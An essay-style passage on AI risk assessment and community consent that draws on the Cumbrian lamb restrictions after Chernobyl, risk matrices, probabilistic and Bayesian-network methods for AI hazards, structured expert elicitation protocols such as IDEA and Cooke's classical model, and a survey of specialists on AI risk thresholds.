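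On 3 July, the government was still waiting for samples to confirm "the expected fall", according to the record of debates in Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Three weeks later it made the ban indefinite. The restrictions had initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep. They still applied to 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria 26 years after the accident, The Independent reported. The last restrictions ended in June 2012.

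The sociologist Brian Wynne and colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the late 1980s. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne argues that the credibility of scientific advice depends on social relationships and identities. The farmers distrusted officials who told them to wait to sell their lambs, because the officials had ignored how hill farms work. Hill farmers normally bring lambs down to better pasture, fatten them for three weeks and sell them. The farmers did not have enough grass to keep the lambs longer, and lambs kept too long lose condition and value. Spring lambs are also hill farms' only significant income of the year.

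The officials' certainty made matters worse, because farmers were used to working with unpredictable conditions. In *The science of the lambs*, Collins and Pinch (2014) quote a local farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

The farmers' expertise had limits too. They understood pasture, sheep and markets, but Nisbet doesn't suggest that they predicted how caesium would behave in peat. They could have corrected the assumption that waiting was harmless, but probably not the mistake about caesium, which other soil scientists might have corrected.

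The episode is also weaker evidence against probabilistic risk assessment than it first appears, because the three-week forecast gave a single outcome, with no probability that the soil would fail to bind the caesium, and so was not a probabilistic assessment. An analyst who asked what could happen should have listed that scenario, and the farmers' knowledge would have helped to estimate its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. They give the example of a man who would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. By their definition, an analyst who ignores farmers has less evidence and is no more rigorous for doing so.

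Dose estimates eventually helped to free the farmers from the restrictions. The limit of 1,000 becquerels in effect treated all lamb above it as unsafe, regardless of how much anyone ate. After surveys in 2010 and 2011, the Food Standards Agency estimated that the most exposed consumers would actually receive between less than 0.05 and 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. The farmers had also come to value measurement because it maintained consumers' confidence in their lamb, and they felt empowered when they helped the monitoring teams and discussed the results with them.

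The dose estimates did not cover what happened to the farming families. Many of the farmers' children became joiners, electricians or chefs instead of farmers, which Nisbet describes as a significant break in a tradition passed down through generations. The restrictions were only part of the cause, because hill farming was already economically fragile. The farmers also disagreed among themselves. Some younger ones accepted the monitoring as a necessary evil, so a safety case citing "the farmers' view" would have to specify whose.

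### Probabilities with little behind them

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher, argues that analysts often state probabilities they have no basis for. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he divides incomplete knowledge into four conditions. The examples here apply them to the plant assistant.

| Condition | Knowledge of probabilities | Knowledge of outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Firm | Firm | How often a well-tested system mishears a word |
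| Uncertainty | Weak | Firm | Whether someone will use the assistant to poison a neighbour |
| Ambiguity | Firm | Contested | Young people will visit elders less, but people disagree about whether this is a loss |
| Ignorance | Weak | Weak | Effects on the language that nobody has thought of |

Conventional risk assessment suits only the first row. For the others, Stirling recommends methods such as testing a range of assumptions, deliberation among people with different views, and flexible, reversible choices. To show how a single study can make a question look much more settled than it is, he cites 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Individual studies gave fairly narrow ranges, but the results differed so much between studies that together they supported no clear ranking of the technologies.

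Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argue in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) that ordinary peer review is inadequate when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. They would add an "extended peer community" of affected people, who can question the evidence and contribute their own. They would still use numbers, and in earlier work they proposed a notation that gives each figure's unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability and its "pedigree", meaning how it was produced. An outsider could then tell a measured rate from a guess with the same value.

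Kaplan and Garrick answer the objection that there is too little data to use probability by defining probability as a measure of belief, meant for situations where data are lacking. They use a lottery to give the numbers a shared meaning. A person who assigns a probability of 0.632 to an event is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A developer that releases a model acts as if the chance of disaster is low enough, whether or not it states a probability. Leaving the probability unstated makes that assumption harder to challenge.

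This reply works well when people agree on the outcomes and lack only frequencies, but less well when experts disagree. Kaplan and Garrick maintain that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same result, but real experts start from different assumptions. Suppose one expert puts the annual probability of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, roughly fifty times the geometric mean of 1 in 100,000, which averages the orders of magnitude. Researchers can score experts on questions with known answers, but these scores do not determine which average to use in every case.

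The reply does not address ambiguity at all, because better probabilities would not settle a disagreement about what counts as a loss.

### Why numbers are worth defending

Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts quantitative risk analysis with qualitative assessments that describe risk with adjectives such as "small". Such a description is hard to disprove. But suppose a plant operator predicts one serious leak per 100 years of operation, and three occur in 50. If the prediction were right, the chance of three or more would be about 1.4%, so the operator has probably underestimated the risk. The forecast for the Cumbrian lambs was also specific enough to be proved wrong. If officials had said only that levels would fall "in due course", they could have defended the claim for years.

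Numbers also allow comparisons between ways of spending money on safety. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the money needed to make one design safer might reduce risk much more if spent on car safety or drinking water. Without such comparisons, attention tends to go to the people with the best lawyers or the most alarming story. A common measure can keep less vocal communities from being overlooked in favor of more vocal ones. It also makes special pleading harder for companies, because a developer that calls its own model's risk "modest" and the same risk in a competitor's model "serious" has to explain the difference.

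The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that public fear is often a poor guide to danger. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he says strong emotions lead people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18, so people could respond to probability when the outcome did not frighten them. A government that followed such fears would spend heavily on vivid but unlikely dangers and neglect ordinary ones that kill more people.

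Sunstein and Slovic disagree about how much of the gap between experts and the public is error. *Rating the Risks* (1979), an earlier study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, found that lay people who rated nuclear power as very risky expected it to cause few deaths in an average year, so they had not simply overestimated the usual death toll. But they expected far more deaths in an exceptionally bad year. One way to separate error from values is to give people better figures and ask again. The figures may change the minds of people who feared a high death toll, but they give people no reason to drop an objection to having a risk imposed on them.

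### How a risk matrix can rank hazards backwards

Organisations that distrust precise numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts probability and severity into bands and gives each combination a rating. The risk analyst Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that such a grid can do worse than chance, and Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain his result in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*

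In the simplest case, each scale has two bands, low and high. A hazard is rated high if it is high on both scales, medium if it is high on only one, and low if it is low on both. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. Suppose too that worse accidents are rarer, so that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity.

| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
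| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard B has more than twice the risk of A or C but a lower rating. The ratings are reversed along the whole line, where the product is always below 0.125 for medium hazards and above it for low ones, apart from ties at the boundary. Using the matrix to pick the riskier of a low and a medium hazard would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time. The pattern is realistic, because safety measures tend to make the most severe accidents rare.

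*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which one fuel leak loses an ounce five times an hour and another loses ten pounds once a week. The first leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week, but the risk matrix ranks the second higher.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much Cox's argument matters in practice, using Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as the argument requires, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. It misordered risks only after the researchers added artificial data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. However, the matrix was coarse, because the risks it rated as low differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them.

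Cox's result is a reason for developers not to translate testimony into "likelihood: low, severity: high" and read off a rating. The testimony would then have the disadvantages of a number without its precision. The result doesn't discredit the testimony itself, which may not rank risks at all, as when an elder says that the poisonous plant has a distinctive smell or a community refuses consent. Cox also judges the matrix by whether it agrees with severity multiplied by frequency, a measure of risk that Kaplan and Garrick consider inadequate. If people reasonably care more about disasters than that product implies, some of the apparent reversals in ranking are not mistakes.

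### From doubts about numbers to trust in a community

Even if analysts cannot list every scenario, a community may not be able to either. The critique therefore favours community judgment only if communities find important scenarios that analysts miss. The Cumbrian case supports this for pasture and prices but not for soil chemistry. Researchers could test the claim more widely by asking analysts and a community for separate lists before a model release, then comparing both lists with what happened.

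Analysts have no special expertise in deciding which losses matter, so the argument about values weakens their authority more. But it does not transfer that authority to any particular group. Relatives who have moved to a city, for example, may want the plant assistant because they no longer live near an elder. Neither this argument nor an error in a probability estimate could establish the community's standing, which would have to come from something else, such as its rights over the knowledge or its exposure to the harm.

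If nobody can justify a probability of disaster, the community's conviction that one is coming is no better founded than the developer's conviction that one isn't. But this ignorance strengthens the case for asking the community's permission, because a developer that cannot say how large a risk is cannot claim that it is small enough to impose on people without their agreement. This supports a right to refuse, although a refusal is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

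### Two attempts to apply the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a spreadsheet workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, which was in early user testing at the time of writing. Assessors go through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. For each entry, they describe step by step how the system could lead to harm and estimate the probability of each step given the one before. To use invented figures, if the probability is 0.5 that a dangerous capability exists, 0.1 that someone then misuses it, and 0.02 that the misuse causes harm, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

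Assessors choose from six bands of severity and nine of likelihood, so they don't need to give exact figures. They also record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result depends on them. Team members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The final result uses the highest estimate that remains.

Searching systematically for hazards is a substantial answer to the problem of missing scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that no list of AI harms can be complete, but a systematic search should find more than a team that examines only familiar dangers. They also recommend asking stakeholders to help identify new hazards. The assessment still relies mainly on the assessors' own expertise, so whether an elder's warning reaches the list depends on whom they invite.

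The bands and the log make weakly supported probabilities easier to recognise, but assessors still have to choose a band. The lowest band is for events less likely than one in a trillion, a probability that no test of an AI model could confirm directly. Keeping the highest estimate protects against complacency, but larger teams will then tend to report a higher risk even if their members are no more worried on average. That makes it harder to compare models assessed by different teams.

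The workbook also uses a matrix to convert the bands into risk levels from 0 to 9. Its finer grid should make reversals less extreme than in Cox's two-by-two example, but very different risks can still share a level. The full record preserves every scenario, but the summary shows only the highest level for each group of system characteristics, so a group with fifty scenarios at that level looks the same as a group with one.

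The severity scale still involves value choices. It runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe and covers harms including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. One of the summary's six categories, erosion of the social fabric, would cover the elders' loss. But the scale measures only the size of a harm, so a loss confined to a small community would rank near the bottom, as it would under OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

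Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a different tool, the Bayesian network, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence others. New evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the rest. Their example covers phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. It links an AI model's command of language and a company's email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious message. They don't calculate a risk estimate from it.

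A simplified calculation shows how such a network would work. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Suppose, for illustration, that filters stop 90% of all phishing messages and that one in five messages is AI-written. About 2.0% of messages sent would then lead to a click. If the AI-written share rose to four in five, the figure would be 4.6%, and filters that stopped 95% would bring it back down to 2.3%. An outsider can see which assumption matters and what evidence would change the result, which makes the estimate easier to audit.

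The network handles uncertainty better than a single estimate, and its builders can add missing variables, but it still requires probabilities for every node. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable and that experts disagree about the severity of theoretical threats. They also warn that the industry may exaggerate threats such as phishing in its reports to increase demand for security products, so special pleading can bias numerical estimates too.

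They want thresholds to be quantitative, but they say that the point at which risk becomes intolerable is a societal question that statistics cannot settle. They also note that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyber risks have not chosen them and are poorly placed to make their concerns heard. The network, however, has no procedure for gathering those concerns. Where data are missing, its designers would use established elicitation methods such as Cooke's, SHELF and IDEA to turn expert judgments into a single probability distribution for each uncertain quantity.

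## Experiments on structured expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, documenting and combining several people's judgments. Engineers began using it in large studies in the 1970s, and analysts now use it when they have too little data to calculate a number they need. Readers usually can't verify an expert's estimate directly, and the same is true of a community's testimony. Elicitation researchers have tried to make such estimates more trustworthy, and have tested some of their methods on questions with known answers. Many of these methods could help a developer record what a community knows, but the researchers' scoring works only for questions of fact.

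### Four protocols

Suppose the developer of the voice assistant for medicinal plants wants to know how many of every 100 people trying to identify an edible plant from a photograph will pick its poisonous look-alike. Nobody has measured this, so the developer assembles a panel of botanists, doctors and elders.

With the Delphi method, each member answers alone. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the members answer again, for one or more rounds. The coordinator then combines the final answers mathematically. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, describes these steps. The members never have to meet. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, describes the reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method.

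The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to Delphi. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe it as follows:

1. Members research the question and privately give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.
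2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names. Members compare their evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but do not try to agree.
3. Each member privately gives a second answer.
4. An analyst averages the second answers, usually with equal weights.

Because members choose their own level of confidence, the analyst has to put their ranges on a common scale. For a member whose best guess is B and lowest value is L, with confidence C, the lower end of the range at a standard level S is B − (B − L) × S/C. The upper end is calculated in the same way. For example, a botanist who gives a lowest value of 6, a highest value of 20 and a best guess of 10, with 60% confidence, would have a range of about 4.7 to 23.3 at the 80% level. Members can correct the new range if it does not match what they believe.

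In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One member's very high estimate raised the average to 10.16, although everyone else estimated 0.50 or less. After discussion, three members changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true density was 0.14.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private answers and a discussion, but the group then agrees on a single set of probabilities. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes these as what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing all the members, so nobody has to give up a personal view. If the members can't agree, the analyst may take an average, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021).

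Roger Cooke's classical model is the only one of the four built around testing the experts. Without seeing one another's answers, panel members answer the real questions and a set of calibration questions, whose correct answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores each member on the calibration questions and uses the scores to weight the members' answers to the real questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least 15 calibration questions in most cases, from the same field and in the same format as the real questions. Ideally, the correct answers to the calibration questions come out shortly after the panel meets, for instance in an official report due the following month.

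Researchers still use and teach these protocols. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains the protocol to people who run clinical trials for rare diseases.

### Cooke's calibration score

For each question, an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the answer. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers to many questions should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions.

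Let M be the number of calibration questions and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true answers that fall into each bin. The analyst calculates

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

D is zero if the shares match the expected proportions exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that such an expert would get a D at least as large as the one observed.

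With 20 questions, a perfect match would be 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins. For an expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2, the calculation is

D = 40 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 40 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) = 1.78

| True answers in each bin | True answers inside the expert's 90% ranges | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 1.78 | 0.62 |
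| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 20 of 20 | 4.21 | 0.24 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.43 | 0.00014 |

The expert in the last row is badly overconfident, since half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The expert in the third row loses some of the score for giving ranges that were too wide.

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two invented experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions and whose best estimates differed on only four. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. The gap comes from a technicality: a true answer equal to the 50th percentile counts towards the bin below it. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

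### From scores to weights

An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke's method therefore includes an information score, which measures how far an expert's probabilities are from being spread evenly over all the values under consideration. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that full range that each bin covers, the score for one question is

I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

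On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. An expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15 despite the wide range, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. The analyst averages the scores over all the calibration questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose one panel member has a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 1.15, for a product of 0.71. An overconfident colleague who gives much narrower ranges has a calibration score of 0.00014 and an information score of 2.3, for a product of 0.0003. The better-calibrated member gets more than 99.9% of their combined weight. Analysts usually also give zero weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff, which they choose to give the combined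 answer the best score.

Some analysts are nervous about giving experts a weight of zero, because it seems to exclude them. Hanea and Nane reply that other members have usually contributed the same knowledge already. This answer is reasonable for a panel estimating bacteria in food, but much weaker when an elder is the last person who knows a particular plant.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

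Most experts do badly on Cooke's test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In 33 later studies, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*). Combined answers did much better, with only 6.7% of 222 combinations from 74 studies scoring below 0.05. A third of the 222 combinations were simple averages, so some of the improvement probably comes from asking several people, however their answers are weighted.

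*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies, but this test favours them because it used the same questions that were used to set the weights.

For a fairer test, they set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to hold back two. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that one-sided would be about 0.001.

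However, the advantage of performance weights came entirely from information, meaning how sharp the answers were. On the held-back questions, performance weights scored about twice as high as equal weights on information but only about 75% as high on calibration. A safety case author who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Colson and Cooke summarise weaker results that critics had found. Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 earlier studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

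Cooke replies that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst holds back one of the tails, the expert who favoured heads appears four times as good on the remaining tosses, and the reweighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32%. The same happens with every toss, so the weighted forecast looks much worse than it is.

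The objection is sound but does not settle the matter. Cooke invented the method he was testing, and in four of the 33 studies performance weights did worse at every split size. The researchers could also test the weights only on the calibration questions, because the true answers to the questions that prompted the studies rarely become known.

### Reputation is a weak guide to accuracy

Without calibration questions, people tend to trust the most respected person in the group. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this habit with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants introduced themselves briefly and rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions. They then answered five to ten questions privately, discussed their answers, and answered again.

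The participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups where most members were strangers. But the ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. Correlations between status and error in the final round ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that higher-status people were more accurate. Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops.

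The study does not show that reputation is worthless. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and five of the six final correlations were in the expected direction. Nor does it show that novices do as well as specialists, since almost everyone had some relevant training. But the results do mean that a developer shouldn't rely on the most eminent toxicologist alone, or assume that a community's most prominent speaker knows the most about poisonous plants. That speaker may still be the right person to announce the community's decision, because that role depends on authority rather than accuracy.

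### Panels on AI risk

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to connect a model's test results to the risk of a cyberattack. They took five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and told the experts to assume that each in turn was the hardest task an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. Earlier forecasters had put this probability at 25% for a group without a model.

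The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They later excluded two of the seven who had misunderstood the question. The workshop lasted two hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss in two separate groups, and two and a half to revise. The final estimates of the remaining five experts were as follows.

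| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

The 58% average for the hardest task does not represent any expert's view, since the closest estimate was almost 12 points away. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solved such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. Murray and colleagues point out that more results from similar exercises would not resolve this disagreement. They recommend studies that directly measure how much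 a model helps people carry out a realistic task.

There were too few participants to tell whether the separate discussions caused the split or the groups started with different views. Some participants also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimates each time. The researchers did not score the experts on calibration questions, so there is no evidence of which group was closer to the truth. The result is a weak measurement of risk but a much better record of judgment, because the researchers published the individual estimates and many of the reasons for them. An outsider can see that the conclusion depends on how closely the exercises resemble real attacks.

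*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA on a larger scale. Its risk models often contain tens of quantities, and experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each one at five levels of AI capability. A model with 20 quantities would require 100 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day, so it makes sense that the experts answer in their own time over a longer period. A community with only a few elders could hardly spare that much of their time.

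Cooke's scoring could in principle improve such panels, for instance if experts predicted the results of safety studies due to be published soon. But the method assumes that people who did well on past questions will do well on the next ones. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the pace of technological change. That pace also makes Cooke's assumption less reliable, because an expert who judged last year's models accurately may misjudge a model with new abilities.

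### What scoring can and cannot measure in a community

Hanea, Hemming and Nane limit structured protocols to questions that someone could, at least hypothetically, verify. They explicitly exclude value judgments and stakeholders' preferences. Cooke's formula shows why, since the analyst cannot calculate s₁ to s₄ without true answers to place in the bins. For the plant assistant, whether this limit excludes a judgment depends on the kind of judgment.

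| Kind of judgment | A question that analysts could score | What they could not score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual report | How many of 100 people will confuse the two plants in photographs? | Nothing, if someone runs the test |
| Relational harm | How many young people will visit an elder in the month after release? | Whether fewer visits would damage the relationship |
| Value judgment | None | Whether convenience is worth the loss |
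| Consent or refusal | None | Whether the community agrees |

A developer could ask people to predict whether the community will refuse, and later score the predictions. But a correct prediction can't replace the community's own decision, and even a very accurate forecaster has no authority to consent for anyone else. Scores on factual questions also shouldn't affect how much a person's values count. For example, a grandmother who overestimates the number of poisonings still has a say in how her grandchildren learn.

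Scoring has problems even for factual reports. An analyst needs to know the answers to the calibration questions, and would probably take them from botanical records or a clinic's files. The questions would then test what outsiders have already written down, while the elders' most valuable knowledge may be unrecorded. An elder could score poorly on poisoning statistics and still be the only person who can tell the two plants apart by smell. A blind test with real leaves would measure that ability better.

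A low calibration score might also reflect trouble with percentiles rather than ignorance of plants. Hanea and Nane warn that unfamiliar ways of framing a question make it much harder to answer, and that experts without statistical training struggle with percentiles. Practice questions and questions about "how many out of 100 people" should help, but the elders may reasonably prefer to explain the danger in words. The developer can then estimate the probability separately and let the elders check that it has understood the danger.

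### Which procedures transfer

Most of an elicitation protocol, including the choice of participants, doesn't depend on the question having a true answer. Hemming and colleagues recommend setting criteria for relevant knowledge, listing candidates and keeping a log of contacts, and they stress transparency when the subject is contentious. A developer could keep the same records of whom it approached in a community, who suggested them, and who declined. The criteria would have to differ with the purpose. A developer looking for overlooked dangers should seek people with varied experience, while one asking for consent has to go to the people with the authority to give it. Averaging a dozen answers wouldn't show what the community as a whole thinks in either case, because that requires an opinion survey.

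Asking for written reasons carries over especially well to community judgments. The two groups in the malware study would have been hard to explain if the study had reported only numbers. A developer can learn what it might change from "we refuse because the recordings belong to the families", but not from a bare refusal. People are still entitled to refuse without giving a reason, and this should not count against them.

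Collecting answers privately before a discussion protects people from pressure to agree with whoever speaks first. This may be especially useful where younger members hesitate to contradict an elder. But in some communities, custom determines who speaks and in what order, and a developer that insisted on private interviews would replace the community's procedure with its own. A community could choose for itself to collect private answers first. If it doesn't, the record should describe how people were able to disagree.

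Hemming and colleagues also have analysts publish each member's final estimate next to the average. Hanea, Hemming and Nane note that there are arguments for not combining experts' answers at all when the experts belong to different schools of thought. A safety case could include a minority's objection next to the community's position. Code names protect people less in a village than on an international panel, because neighbours may recognise someone from a single opinion. The dissenters should therefore decide whether their objection appears.

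At the end of an IDEA elicitation, the experts review the results and sign them off. For a community, this might be the most important step, because people could find their own statements and correct them before the developer relied on them.

### What is lost when a group's position is split

A council may reach a decision that no average of its members' answers reproduces. Suppose three council members consider two claims about the plant assistant, and each would refuse the assistant only if both claims were true.

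| Member | Young people will visit elders less | That loss would be unacceptable | Refuse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council refuses release if it votes on each claim and accepts what follows, but a developer that asks each member only for a conclusion finds a two-to-one majority in favor. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Every member has answered honestly and consistently, and the difference comes entirely from the procedure. A developer that interviews members separately and counts their conclusions has therefore made a decision that belonged to the council.

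Collecting answers separately also misses the promises that an agreement depends on. Younger members might accept the community's refusal of the assistant for now because the elders have promised to teach a weekly class. In private interviews, they could truthfully say they would like to have the assistant. The developer would then count them as supporters of its release and miss both the bargain and the condition under which the community might reconsider.

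A group's agreed position can hide pressure or indifference, which is a good reason to keep some individual answers. SHELF keeps both the private judgments and the joint result, but its "rational impartial observer" is a poor model for a community's decision. An observer with no stake in the outcome is useful for estimating how many people will be poisoned, but parents' decisions about how their children should learn about plants matter because the parents have a stake.

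Hanea, Hemming and Nane point out that researchers cannot cross-validate a figure that exists only as a consensus, so the developer could ask individuals for factual estimates before the community meets. The safety case should then include the community's position, its conditions and any refusal in full, in words the community has approved.

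## Surveys, consultations and community statements on AI risk

An expert panel can estimate how many people a faulty plant assistant would poison, but it cannot determine how many poisonings are acceptable or who should decide. Researchers and developers have put such questions to specialists and the public in surveys and consultations. Some communities have also published positions that no developer requested.

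### What 166 specialists want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first survey of opinion on where limits for advanced AI should come from. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In autumn 2024, 166 of the invitees rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings most relevant to community judgment were as follows.

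| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outside actors should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold | 1.56 |
| Academic and research institutions should have input into thresholds | 1.43 |
| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The people most affected by the risks should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
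| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should follow people's revealed preferences | −0.02 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement on verifiability had the highest average agreement of all 98. Support for numerical thresholds was much weaker, and 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. These specialists evidently don't think a limit must be a number for outsiders to verify it. A rule such as "no release without the council's agreement" would be easy to verify, since an outsider would only have to find out whether the council agreed. The survey doesn't show whether respondents would have supported such a rule, because none of its statements mentions consent or refusal.

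The respondents wanted affected people to be heard, but rated their input slightly below that of AI companies. Only about 125 people answered those questions, so the difference is too small to mean much. Some respondents doubted that the public, including the people most at risk, knew enough about the technology to contribute. That concern is fair when a developer is deciding how to test a model for hacking skills, but it has little force when the developer needs to know how people identify a poisonous plant or what they would regard as a loss.

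"Revealed preferences" are the levels of risk that people seem to accept in ordinary life, for instance by driving. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used them to estimate that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. A limit derived from driving would therefore be far too lax for a model that people did not choose to be exposed to. The specialists were neutral overall on using revealed preferences and preferred to base risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63). But they had no opportunity to rate the obvious alternative of asking the public directly how much risk it would accept.

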